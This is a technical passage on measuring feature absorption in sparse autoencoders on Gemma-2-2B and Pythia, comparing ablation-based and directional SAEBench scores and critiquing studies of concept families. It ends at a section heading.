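The example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 is its main latent for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants of the word such as "SHORT".

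Latent 1085 doesn't look much like a letter latent. Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for 6510, which must therefore be about 0.6. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S-words. What a latent adds along the probe direction is its strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with p. If we write x for the usual strength of 6510, the two contributions are

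latent 6510 on another S-word: x × 0.6 = 0.6x

latent 1085 on "short": 5x × 0.12 = 0.6x

So latent 1085 adds about as much of the S direction to the model's activation as latent 6510 would have. Someone who ranked latents by cosine alone would pick 6510, which does not fire on this word, and would have little reason to look at 1085. A latent's cosine depends only on the direction in which it writes, so it is the same for every token, but the latent's contribution also depends on how strongly it fires.

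The ablation result was much clearer. Switching off latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Differences between logits are logarithms of probability ratios, so a drop of 6 means that the probability of S falls by a factor of about 400 relative to the geometric mean of the other letters' probabilities.

To find out which part of latent 1085 was responsible, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe component from its decoder vector:

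d′ = d − (d · p) p

They then repeated the ablation with d′ in place of d, and the effect almost disappeared. Because the cosine between d and p is only 0.12, d′ still has more than 99% of the length of d. Nearly everything that latent 1085 writes can therefore be removed with little effect on the model's answer, as long as the small component along p stays. This rules out the possibility that the latent affects the spelling through some other aspect of "short". The result is strong evidence for one latent on one token, but the absorption rate counts other cases without this control.

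### Why *SAEBench* dropped ablation

Ablation at the word's own token works only in layers where the answer still depends on that token. In the early layers, a model gathers information about a word at the word's position. Attention, which passes information between tokens, later copies the information needed for the answer to the end of the prompt. Chanin and colleagues traced this with activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen positions and layers to see how the output changes. On a sample prompt in Gemma-2-2B, information about the first letter of "dog" moved at around layer 18. Changing the activation at "dog" after that has almost no effect on the answer, because the D has already been copied. They therefore used the measure only on layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. They believe that absorption also occurs in SAEs on later layers, but the measure cannot detect it there.

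Their appendix adds that the model has to perform the task reliably when prompted and answer in a single token, and that the ablations make the measure slow. It then sketches a replacement that compares each latent's contribution along p with the activation's total along p. *SAEBench* adopted this idea, mainly because a benchmark should work at every layer. Its developers had also inspected cases by hand and found that, in some SAEs, most involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents, or both, patterns that the ablation measure misses.

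The two measures are closer than they look. Write g for the gradient of m with respect to the activation, averaged along the path of the ablation. Then, for a latent i,

ablation effect ≈ fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

contribution along the probe = fᵢ (dᵢ · p)

Both measures start from what the latent adds to the activation, fᵢdᵢ. The ablation measure compares it with g, the direction to which the model's answer is sensitive, and the directional measure compares it with p, the direction from which a probe can read the letter. If g and p point the same way, the two measures rank the latents identically. After layer 17, g at the word's token is close to zero while p is as easy to find as before, so only the directional measure is still usable. But a high score then no longer shows that the model uses what the latent adds. kubadvorak found in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* that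 the two measures disagree on capitalisation.

### The directional measure

The score treats the projection of the activation on the probe direction, a · p, as the amount of the concept that the SAE has to account for. M is the sum of the main latents' contributions fᵢ (dᵢ · p), and A is the same sum for the absorbing latents. *SAEBench* counts absorption on a token under three conditions:

- the probe classifies the token correctly
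- M < a · p, so the main latents leave part of the concept unexplained
- A / (a · p) is at least a set threshold

Only latents with a positive contribution and a high enough cosine can count towards A. If a token meets the conditions, its score is

A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is 0. Mean absorption is the average over all tokens that the probe gets right. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues call the same quantity the absorption fraction. Since the charts in the *SAEBench* paper show one minus the score, so that higher is better, a reader comparing numbers across papers has to check which way round they are.

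The full absorption count is stricter and closer to the original measure. It requires every main latent to be inactive and a single other latent to contribute a large share of a · p.

Published accounts of the thresholds differ. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies the benchmark to a new SAE design, gives the most complete account. For mean absorption, up to three latents may count as absorbing. Each must have a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of a · p. For full absorption, every main latent must be below 10⁻⁸, and the latent with the largest contribution must supply at least 40% of a · p and have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. The paper averages the scores over letters, excluding letters whose probes have an F1 score of 0.6 or less.

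Four invented tokens show how these rules work. For each token, a · p is 10, and all the other latents pass the cosine tests.

| Main latents contribute | Other latents contribute | Mean absorption score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 from one latent | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 / 9.5 = 0.47 | No, the main latents fire |
| 7 | 3 from one latent | 0, because 3 is under 40% | No |
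| 0 | 1.5 from each of five latents | 1 | No, the largest share is 15% |

In the last row, the three largest contributions add up to 4.5, which passes the 40% test. The score is 4.5 / (4.5 + 0) = 1, even though the three latents supply less than half of the concept direction. A score of 1 therefore means that the main latents' contribution counts as 0, but the absorbing latents may still account for only part of the concept. The rest may come from latents that the rule leaves out, the SAE's constant offset or its reconstruction error.

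The threshold has a different effect in the third row, where another latent supplies 30% of the concept but the token scores 0, the same as a token with no absorption. If that latent supplied 4.1 and the main latents 5.9, the score would be 0.41.

### Which settings did a study use?

The December 2024 announcement of *SAEBench* described only a test for a single absorbing latent, which had to have a cosine of at least 0.025 and supply at least 40% of the projection. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on another SAE design, gives the same two numbers as the benchmark's original settings. But the parameter table in the *SAEBench* paper sets the required share to 0, the minimum cosine to −1 and the maximum number of absorbing latents to the size of the dictionary. Taken literally, these values remove all three restrictions, so any active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing.

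That would make a large difference. Suppose a main latent whose decoder vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe fires on a token along with 80 unrelated latents, all equally strongly. If the unrelated decoder vectors point in random directions, about 40 of them will have a small positive cosine with the probe, averaging 0.017. Together they add about 40 × 0.017 = 0.68, slightly more than the main latent's 0.6. The unrelated latents with negative cosines would cancel this contribution in the reconstruction, but the score leaves them out. If the token also meets the remaining condition, M < a · p, it gets an absorption score of about 0.5 even though nothing has been absorbed.

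A minimum cosine of 0.1 prevents this, since that is nearly five times the typical size of a random cosine in 2,304 dimensions. In full absorption, the cosine only has to reach 0.025, so the 40% rule provides the protection instead. If a · p is 0.6, a latent with a cosine of 0.025 would have to fire almost ten times as strongly as the main latent usually does to supply 40% of it. Decoder vectors in a trained SAE aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Absorption scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same thresholds, and saying that a study followed *SAEBench* doesn't specify which ones it used.

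In the benchmark's December 2024 results, ReLU SAEs appeared to absorb less than other designs. After the team improved its training method, ReLU SAEs absorbed the most. The team believes the earlier SAEs had low absorption scores because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired on any input. Dead latents make an SAE effectively narrower, and narrower SAEs absorb less. A low absorption score can therefore result from poor training, so it should appear alongside the SAE's reconstruction error and share of dead latents.

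### What each test takes for granted

| | Ablation rate | Full absorption | Mean absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | Silent | Silent | May fire, but too weakly |
| Absorbing latents | One, with a lead of 1.0 in effect | One, with 40% of the projection | Up to three, with 40% together |
| Use of the probe direction | Finds the misses and filters candidates | Also measures the absorption | Also measures the absorption |
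| Model must answer a prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 17 | All | All |

All three scores need a clean concept direction, but errors in that direction affect the directional scores more. If a probe for S also picks up a little of something else, the ablation measure may let a few unsuitable candidates through its cosine filter, but the required lead of 1.0 will remove most of them. In the directional scores, the same error affects every contribution and the total. This may be a problem in small models. *SAEBench* found different absorption patterns in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and suggests that the smaller model may represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

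Dividing by a · p can also cause problems because the directional score leaves out the probe's offset. A logistic probe classifies a token by comparing a · p with a cut-off that depends on this offset. If the cut-off is near or below zero, the probe can classify a token correctly even when a · p is tiny, and almost any latent could then supply 40% of it. This may be rare for first letters, but anyone who trains a probe for a new concept can check the range of a · p among the tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

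The assumption of one dominant absorber suits first letters, where the absorbing latent is often specific to a single word, as latent 1085 is to "short". When a token has several relevant latents at different levels, such as "dog", "mammal" and "pet", they may share the concept direction. The ablation rate and full absorption would miss many such cases, so a low result from either would be hard to interpret. Mean absorption, however, allows for up to three absorbing latents.

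The third assumption, which matters only for the ablation measure, is that the model can already do the task. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B had high accuracy on the first-letter task for both short and long tokens when the prompt contained ten examples. Its ability to spell out the whole word declined with length. A test on the fifth letter, for example, would therefore mix errors caused by switching off a latent with errors the model was already making, and switching off a latent can't do much harm to an answer that was already wrong.

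### When a probe and an intervention disagree

Researchers usually look for latents whose activity goes along with some behaviour, using correlations or probes. They then try to change the behaviour by switching those latents off or by steering, which means adding a multiple of the decoder vector to the activation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether the evidence from correlations and probes predicts the results of these interventions.

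They compared two predictions of how much an intervention will change the log-probability of the model's answer. The probe-implied change comes from a regression of that log-probability on a latent's score across prompts. It multiplies the regression coefficient by the average change that the intervention makes to the score. The other prediction, which they call the attribution, uses the model's own gradient:

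attribution = average over prompts of (change to the activation · gradient of the output)

The experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and giving a word's last letter. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe-implied change did so in only 17 to 35%. For steering, the attribution was typically about 3 to 5% as large as the probe's coefficient, so the coefficient greatly overestimated the effect of intervening.

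The sign comparison is somewhat strict, because it counts a probe prediction of exactly zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents had a noticeable attribution but a probe-implied change of practically zero. Almost none of these latents fired on the last token of the prompt, which is the only position the probe reads, whereas ablation also switches them off at earlier tokens. Such cases probably don't fully explain the probe's errors, because they were rare in Llama, where the probe still got only 35% of the signs right. However, that figure is based on only 23 latent-task pairs.

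Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions always splits into three parts. One arises when the model's response is curved, because the slope of a line fitted across many prompts can differ from the slope at any one of them. Another arises because ablation removes different amounts on different prompts. If a latent fires most strongly where the model is most sensitive to it, multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity gives the wrong result.

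The remaining part, the omitted-variable term, matters most for absorption. Suppose two numbers in the activation are always equal, but the model uses only the second. A regression on the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, yet changing the first number alone doesn't affect the output. Guo and colleagues point out that splitting and absorption can create this situation by spreading a concept across latents whose scores depend on each other.

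Their percentages don't carry over to the *SAEBench* score, because the regression predicts the model's answer from a single latent at the last token, while a first-letter probe predicts a spelling label from the whole activation at the word. But the omitted-variable problem still applies, since a logistic regression can give weight to anything that correlates with the letter S in the vocabulary, whether or not later layers use it. A latent that writes along that part of p would get credit for absorbing the letter without affecting how the model spells.

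The same doubt applies to the main latents, since k-sparse probing selects latents for how well they detect a letter, not for how much they influence the answer. Chanin and colleagues tested this influence for first letters by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. In the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this often moved the model's answer substantially towards the new letter. But the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could account for some of the failures, because setting a main latent to zero makes no difference on a word where it was already inactive and another latent supplies the letter.

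Guo and colleagues' results also support estimating ablation effects from gradients, as long as the latent isn't changed too much. When they steered a latent by as much as its largest observed activation, the attribution nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half for most latents. Ablation never moves a latent further than its own activation on the token, and integrated gradients follow the whole path, so the estimates in the absorption rate should be reasonably accurate. The gradient takes only one backward pass per prompt, so a study that uses the directional score on an early layer could also report fᵢ (dᵢ · g) next to fᵢ (dᵢ · p) for every latent it calls absorbing. This would not help with first letters on the last eight layers of Gemma-2-2B, because the gradient at the word's token is nearly zero there.

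## What can decoder vectors show about a family of concepts?

A latent's decoder vector is the same on every token, so a researcher can compare the decoder vectors of "fruit", "apple" and "pear" latents without labelling any text. Decoder-based measures therefore take little work and can cover a whole family of concepts at once. However, they do not measure absorption directly, because absorption is a latent's failure to fire, which depends on the encoder.

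Decoder vectors are a good guide to what a latent does once it is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each decoder vector by the model's unembedding vectors to see which tokens the latent would make more likely. They then switched off latents whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the logit of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Switching off a comparison latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length changed that logit by no more than about 0.13. But Liu and Deng ran each test on the text where the latent fired most strongly, so the results don't cover words where a latent should have fired and didn't.

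### Reading the toy dictionary without its inputs

The merged dictionary for "short" shows how absorption appears in the weights. The parent latent has encoder p − c and decoder p, and the child latent has encoder √2 c and decoder (p + c)/√2. The cosines between these vectors differ clearly from those in the clean dictionary.

| Cosine between | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's decoder and child's decoder | 0 | 0.71 |
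| Parent's encoder and its own decoder | 1 | 0.71 |
| Child's encoder and its own decoder | 1 | 0.71 |
| Parent's encoder and child's encoder | 0 | −0.71 |

If a dictionary has no obvious parent latent, a researcher can instead compute a family direction from activations, for example by averaging them over words for fruit, and compare the decoder vectors with that direction.

The same weights can be correct for a different model. Suppose that p is the direction for lemons and (p + c)/√2 is the direction for limes, and that either fruit can occur without the other. The two latents score 1 and 0 on a lemon, 0 and 1 on a lime, and 1 and 1 when both fruits are present. The reconstruction is exact in every case, and no latent has a gap. These four vectors amount to absorption only if the second concept implies the first, and the weights don't show whether it does.

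### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

In the toy example, absorption requires that the encoder and decoder be free to differ. If the parent's decoder copied its encoder, it would write −c into the reconstruction of other S-words. *Broken Latents*, a post on SAEs and co-occurring features, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* both report that a tied SAE, whose encoder and decoder vectors must be identical, doesn't show absorption in this simple case. The cosine between encoder and decoder is always 1 in a tied SAE, so it can't serve as a measure there.

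Chanin and colleagues suggest using the mismatch to detect absorption in ordinary SAEs, while warning that it may have other causes. The size of the mismatch could in principle be informative. If a parent latent has lost n equally strong, orthogonal children, its encoder is p − c₁ − c₂ − … − cₙ, and the cosine with its decoder is

1/√(1 + n)

The value is 0.71 with one lost child and 0.33 with eight, so a letter latent with gaps on many words should stand out more than a latent with one gap.

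However, ordinary latents are already mismatched. Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, and about 0.55 in the early layers. In a different collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma figures throughout the model. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore be unusually low in some SAEs and unusually high in others.

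One harmless cause of a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder is that the latent can read one thing and write another. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found many latents whose encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none whose decoder vectors matched a coherent group of output tokens. Near the end of the model, the pattern reversed. Another cause is the lemon-and-lime situation. In a LessWrong comment, k uhlig quotes a report on trained SAEs, apparently from Anthropic, according to which latents with similar decoder vectors have encoders offset from each other to prevent crosstalk. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.6, an encoder at right angles to the other latent's decoder has a cosine of at most 0.8 with its own decoder. If both encoders are offset this way and lie in the plane of the two decoders, their cosine with each other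 is negative. So even a negative encoder cosine combined with a positive decoder cosine, the most distinctive entry in the toy example, isn't enough to identify absorption.

Hedging mixes the child into the parent's encoder and decoder about equally, so it leaves no such mismatch. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues used this difference to build a decoder-based measure of hedging. They argue that when an SAE gains a new child latent, absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder, so any systematic change in the old decoder vectors must come from hedging. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far each old decoder vector had moved within the space spanned by the new ones. As a control, they trained the original SAE on the same additional text. They also subtracted the movement within the span of 64 random vectors, since any change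 will have some small component there. The measure works because it compares two dictionaries, one with latents the other lacks, and a single cosine from one dictionary provides no such comparison.

### Looking for pairs with the same effect

One might find absorption without choosing the concepts in advance by searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects but never fire on the same token. For "short", switching off either the parent latent or the child latent should weaken an S latent in a later SAE. Switching off the child latent should also weaken a later latent for that word.

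A trial on Gemma-2-2B took latents from one Gemma Scope SAE and measured how each one changed the latents of a later SAE. It recorded these changes as a vector for each latent, then computed the cosine between the vectors for pairs of latents. If the method worked, absorbing pairs should have formed a separate group with high cosines. No such group appeared, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both the high and low ends of the range.

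Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated, and others had never fired together in about a million prompts but did so on a prompt written to activate both. Another kind of false positive was a pair of single-word latents, such as one for "Barack" and one for "Obama", which never fire on the same token but affect the model in similar ways. Categories would add more of these false positives, since "apple" and "pear" latents also have similar effects and are seldom active together. The method also misses pairs when the later SAE has absorbed "starts with S" in the same way as the earlier one, because the two latents then no longer affect the same later latent.

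### When is a shared direction cheaper?

Zhang and colleagues begin from a mathematical model of a family and derive the conditions under which an SAE should represent it by a single direction. They write the vector for each child concept as

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the parent direction, rᵢ is what distinguishes child i, and α sets the size of that difference. All the v and r vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. It is the same parent-plus-residual pattern that Park and colleagues derived for the unembeddings. If k children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their vectors:

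x = kv + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

The cost of a reconstruction is its squared error plus λ for every active latent. (This λ multiplies L0, whereas the λ in the standard SAE loss multiplies L1.) A dictionary with one latent per child can rebuild x exactly but needs k active latents. A dictionary with only a parent latent can fire it at strength k and reproduce kv, but it misses k residuals, each of which adds α² to the squared error. The costs are

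children only: λk

parent only: α²k + λ

The parent-only dictionary is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk. Rearranging gives λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, so for k of 2 or more the threshold is

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. The table shows the losses at λ = 0.4, a penalty between those two thresholds.

| Active children | Threshold | Cost with children only | Cost with parent only |
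|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

With the same penalty, separate latents give a lower loss for two fruits, while a shared latent gives a lower loss for four. With one active child, the parent-only dictionary never has the lower loss, because both dictionaries use one latent and only the parent-only one leaves an error. This matters for language because a token such as "apple" usually names one fruit. A later token in a list of fruits might carry information about several, but the theory applies only if they are present in the same activation.

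The formula predicts parent-only coding. Neither of the two dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues compare can show absorption, because one has no parent latent to stop firing and the other has no child latents to fire in the parent's place.

An SAE also does not have to choose between the parent latent and the child latents, because a wide SAE can hold them all and the penalty applies only to those that fire. With λ = 0.4, such a dictionary would use the "apple" latent for one apple and the "fruit" latent for four different fruits, which gives a lower total loss than either restricted dictionary. Its "fruit" latent would then not fire when only one fruit was present. So minimizing the same loss can lead to absorption, but only in a dictionary that the threshold leaves out.

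Zhang and colleagues consider mixed dictionaries with a parent latent and some separate residuals. If four children are active and the SAE fires the parent and one residual, the error is 0.75 and the cost is 0.75 + 2λ. This is lower than the parent-only cost when λ is below 0.25 and lower than the children-only cost when λ is above 0.375, so it can't be lower than both. They prove that the same is true of every such mixture that uses more than one latent but fewer than k.

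They checked the threshold on artificial data for 30 combinations of family size and α². The penalty at which parent-only coding had the lower loss on half the samples was never more than 5.3% from the prediction. This check compared the two codes' losses directly, so it tests the algebra and the use of a typical k for data in which k varies, but not what an SAE learns. To test that, they trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the change between codes came within one step of the predicted setting. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside residuals.

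### Three notions of absorption

To keep their prediction apart from earlier results, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three notions of absorption:

- Structural absorption concerns what the dictionary contains. Above the threshold, the cheaper of the two dictionaries has only a parent latent.
- Per-sample firing concerns whether a child latent fires on an activation that contains several children.
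- Subset skipping concerns whether a latent fires on all members of its concept or misses some of them. They attribute this notion to *A is for Absorption*.

Their theorem applies only to structural absorption. Even there, the test in their appendix cannot establish parent-only coding. It checks whether a trained dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent, but a dictionary with clean parent and child latents passes too. The test needs to show as well that the child latents are missing.

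They also describe subset skipping differently from *A is for Absorption*. They say a child latent skips members of a concept, while in that paper the parent latent has the gaps. They link these gaps to hedging, which Chanin and colleagues treat as a separate problem with a separate cause.

The distinction explains how a Matryoshka SAE could have fewer gaps in its parent latents and still lose its child latents sooner. These SAEs have nested groups of latents, and the small first group is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. Earlier work found that they reduce absorption. Zhang and colleagues predict a lower threshold for them, α² instead of α²k/(k − 1), provided that the first latent aligns with the parent. With α² = 0.25 and four active children, representing the residuals would stop lowering the total loss at a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.33.

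### Similarity that comes with the category

The model also shows how similar a child's vector should be to its parent's. Since v and r are orthogonal and have length one, the dot product of v + αr with v is 1, and the length of v + αr is √(1 + α²). The cosine is therefore

cos(child, parent) = 1/√(1 + α²)

For two children of the same parent, the same calculation gives a cosine of 1/(1 + α²). With α² = 0.25, a child has a cosine of 0.89 with its parent and 0.80 with each sibling. With α² = 1, the cosines are 0.71 and 0.50.

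These high cosines can occur without any latent failing to fire. In the children-only dictionary, every child latent has a cosine of 0.89 with the parent direction, yet there is no parent latent that could have a gap. When there is a parent latent, whether it fires depends on the activation. In the toy example's merged weights, the child's decoder has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's, regardless of the input. The parent latent doesn't fire on p + c. On 2p + c, where the parent concept is twice as strong, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at √2, and together they reconstruct the input exactly.

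A low cosine doesn't rule out absorption either. The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, but it fired strongly enough to supply the letter. In the parent-plus-residual formula, 0.12 corresponds to an α of about 8, so the part specific to "short" is about eight times as long as the part along the S direction. Because an absorbing latent for a letter can score 0.12 while a harmless latent for a category scores 0.89, raw similarity to the parent can't distinguish a direction that a child inherits from one that an SAE has moved out of its parent latent.

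### A prediction that failed

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia-160M, using a public TopK SAE on layer 6 with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token. They preregistered the test, fixing the method and the pass mark before taking the measurements. They took noun categories from WordNet, each with four to ten single-token members, and 50 of these families passed their filters.

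For each family, they estimated v and α² from the activations of its members. They had no count of how many children were active in an activation, so they put the family size K in place of k:

estimated threshold = α²K/(K − 1)

They then found the latent that fired most strongly on each example and recorded the share of each family's examples that had the same top latent, using the most common one. If a shared parent latent represented the family, it should be the top latent on most examples. Families with a high threshold should be less likely to have such a latent, so they predicted a negative correlation between the threshold and this share. To pass, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, had to be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41.

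Family size accounts for much of this correlation. Suppose every child has a latent of its own and the family shares nothing. The most common winner comes first on a quarter of the examples in a family of four, but on only a tenth in a family of ten. The factor K/(K − 1) also falls, from 1.33 to 1.11. Small families therefore tend to score higher on both measures, which produces a positive correlation even without a parent latent. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for family size, the correlation fell to +0.14.

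But removing a misleading positive correlation doesn't produce the predicted negative one. The results missed the pass mark for all three ways of estimating the parent direction and at all four layers tested. They also varied with the SAE's width, contrary to the theory, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests the theory really does fail to transfer.

A replication on activations from another part of the network gave correlations of +0.12 in Pythia-160M and +0.49 in the larger Pythia-410M. Family size is a less convincing explanation for these results. The paper states that controlling for size eliminates the correlation in these runs, but also that it changes the correlation by at most 0.05. Both can't be true for Pythia-410M, because a change that small would leave a correlation of at least +0.44.

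### The family-level gap

After this failure, Zhang and colleagues developed a measure that uses decoder vectors instead of the winning latent. For each family, it takes the similarity between the dictionary and the parent direction and subtracts the average similarity between the dictionary and the child directions:

gap = parent score − average child score

A dictionary that represents the parent better than the children has a large gap, so families with higher thresholds should have smaller gaps. At layer 6, the parent direction was the average activation of the family. At layer 11, it was the first principal component, the direction in which the centred activations vary most. The researchers chose both versions on a discovery set of 50 families, then froze the method before testing it on new WordNet families. The correlations below all control for family size.

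| | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery families | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Held-out families | −0.605 | −0.914 |
| Number of held-out families | 75 | 41 |
| p-value against shuffled siblings, held-out | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The p-values come from 500 shuffles, each of which replaced the children of every family with children from other families. No shuffle matched the real correlations, so their p-value is 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give. At layer 11, the version based on the family average fell within the shuffled range, with a p-value of 0.108, which shows that the test can also detect a weak result.

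The pattern is not an accident of the first 50 families, and it depends on real WordNet groupings. The held-out test is a substantial safeguard because it excluded the parent categories and words of the discovery set. Zhang and colleagues chose their statistic after their original test had failed, and settled on different directions for the two layers. The held-out test can confirm that this statistic gives the same result on new families, but it can't show whether the statistic measures parent-only coding.

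The correlations may not support the theory's particular formula. When family size is held fixed, the factor K/(K − 1) is constant, so the estimated threshold ranks families by α² alone. The correlations then show only that the gap is smaller in families whose members differ more from one another. The number of active children, on which the formula depends, contributes almost nothing to them.

The gap may also fail to distinguish the arrangements that matter. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as similarities between directions in the activations and decoder vectors. If each score is the cosine similarity between a direction and its closest decoder vector, the model gives the following results for α² = 0.25.

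| Dictionary | Parent score | Child score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full child vectors only | 0.89 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Parent only | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Parent and separate residuals | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Parent and full child vectors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parent-only dictionary has the same gap as the dictionary a reader would want, which has a parent and separate residuals. The last row shows the arrangement in which absorption can happen, and its gap is 0 whether or not the parent latent ever fails to fire.

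On the same reading, the negative correlation could arise without any family switching to parent-only coding. If every family has only full child latents, the gap still falls from −0.11 at α² = 0.25 to −0.29 at α² = 1, because the children move further from their shared direction as α² rises. Shuffling siblings tests whether the groupings matter, but it can't rule out this explanation, which also depends on real families.

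Layer 11, which produces the study's strongest correlations, raises another problem. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the data first. In the parent-plus-residual model, that average contains all of v, so subtracting it leaves only differences between the children. If Zhang and colleagues centred each family on its own average, the component they call the parent direction would follow a contrast within the family, such as citrus fruits against berries, rather than what its members share.

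Their argument against hedging doesn't work either. They describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and report a median cosine of 0.94 between the two for the most common winning latents at layer 6. But hedging affects both sides about equally, so a hedged latent should also have a high cosine. If anything, 0.94 is evidence that these latents aren't strongly affected by absorption, at least of the toy-model kind.

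Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffled families don't match the real ones in word frequency, decoder length, depth in the hierarchy and spelling similarity all at once. Frequency could matter a good deal because common words are more likely to have their own latents, which would raise the child scores, and they may also differ more in their activations. The family-level result also covers only one small model and one collection of SAEs. The run on Pythia-410M repeated only the failed test.

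### Changing the activations directly

To test whether the model uses the family directions, Zhang and colleagues added them to its activations at layer 6. They measured the change in the logit margin, the lead of the correct parent category over the alternatives.

| Intervention | Median change in margin |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
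| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The results with the reversed sign and the random direction show that not every disturbance of the same size has the same effect. However, the parent and child directions had equal effects, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to a set of related directions and not to a particular parent latent. By the cosine formula, the child direction contains most of the parent direction, so it would be expected to raise the parent's margin. Adding only the part of the child direction that is perpendicular to the parent would be more informative, and they name this as a next step.

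The effects are also small. A change of 0.0523 multiplies the odds of the parent category by about 1.05, and removing the parent direction lowers those odds by less than 1%. So adding the direction slightly affects the model's output, but there is hardly any evidence that the model needs the direction to name the category.

In a further experiment, they combined stored activations for one to four children and passed the result through the SAE. Activity along the parent direction rose with the number of children, with a rank correlation of 0.963 at layer 6. If the activations are added together, as in the model, this rise is almost inevitable because each child adds another copy of v. The experiment shows that the SAE responds to the parent direction, but not that it drops the separate children as the threshold implies.

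Detecting that would require recording which latents fire on each member of the family. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for GPT-2, extending the benchmark's activation-based absorption scores from first letters to families of concepts.

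## When a concept's latent stays silent, has another latent absorbed it?

A record of which latents fire on each word shows where a concept's main latent doesn't fire, but not why. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes this as a sign of absorption when a probe still finds the concept and another active latent aligns with the probe. Otherwise, there may be another cause.

| Reason for the miss | What the activations show |
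|---|---|
| Absorption | The probe finds the concept, and a more specific latent supplies its direction |
| Weak encoding | The probe fails or barely succeeds, and no latent supplies much of the direction |
| Concept spread over several latents | The probe finds the concept, but only a combination of latents tracks it |
| No latent for the concept | Even the best available latent misses a large share of the instances |
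| Wrong label | The token is not an instance, as with "dog" in a sentence about hot dogs |

For first letters, Chenhao Zhang, Chris Lin and colleagues counted how many misses were absorbed, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind *HiPACE*.)

### Latents as sets of tokens

Chenhao Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of tokens that carry its label, and a latent as the set of tokens on which it fires. They count one set as inside another if at least 70% of its tokens are also in the other. Two latents are incomparable if neither is inside the other. These comparisons need no probe, but they ignore how strongly a latent fires, so a token on which it barely fires counts as much as any other.

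The experiment used 168,964 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, each at the end of a first-letter prompt, and activations from layer 12. The 36 SAEs came from *SAEBench*. Half were ReLU and half were TopK. Each type came in three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with six sparsity levels per size. A probe on the activations predicted the correct first letter for 95.8% of the test tokens.

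The team chose each letter's main latents by how well their encoder vectors matched the probe, using the same F1 rule as Chanin and colleagues to allow for splitting. They counted a miss as absorbed if it met the conditions for full absorption in *SAEBench*. For a separate analysis, they used the letter's smallest cover, the latent that fires on the fewest tokens overall among those that fire on at least 70% of the letter's tokens.

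### Which misses are absorbed?

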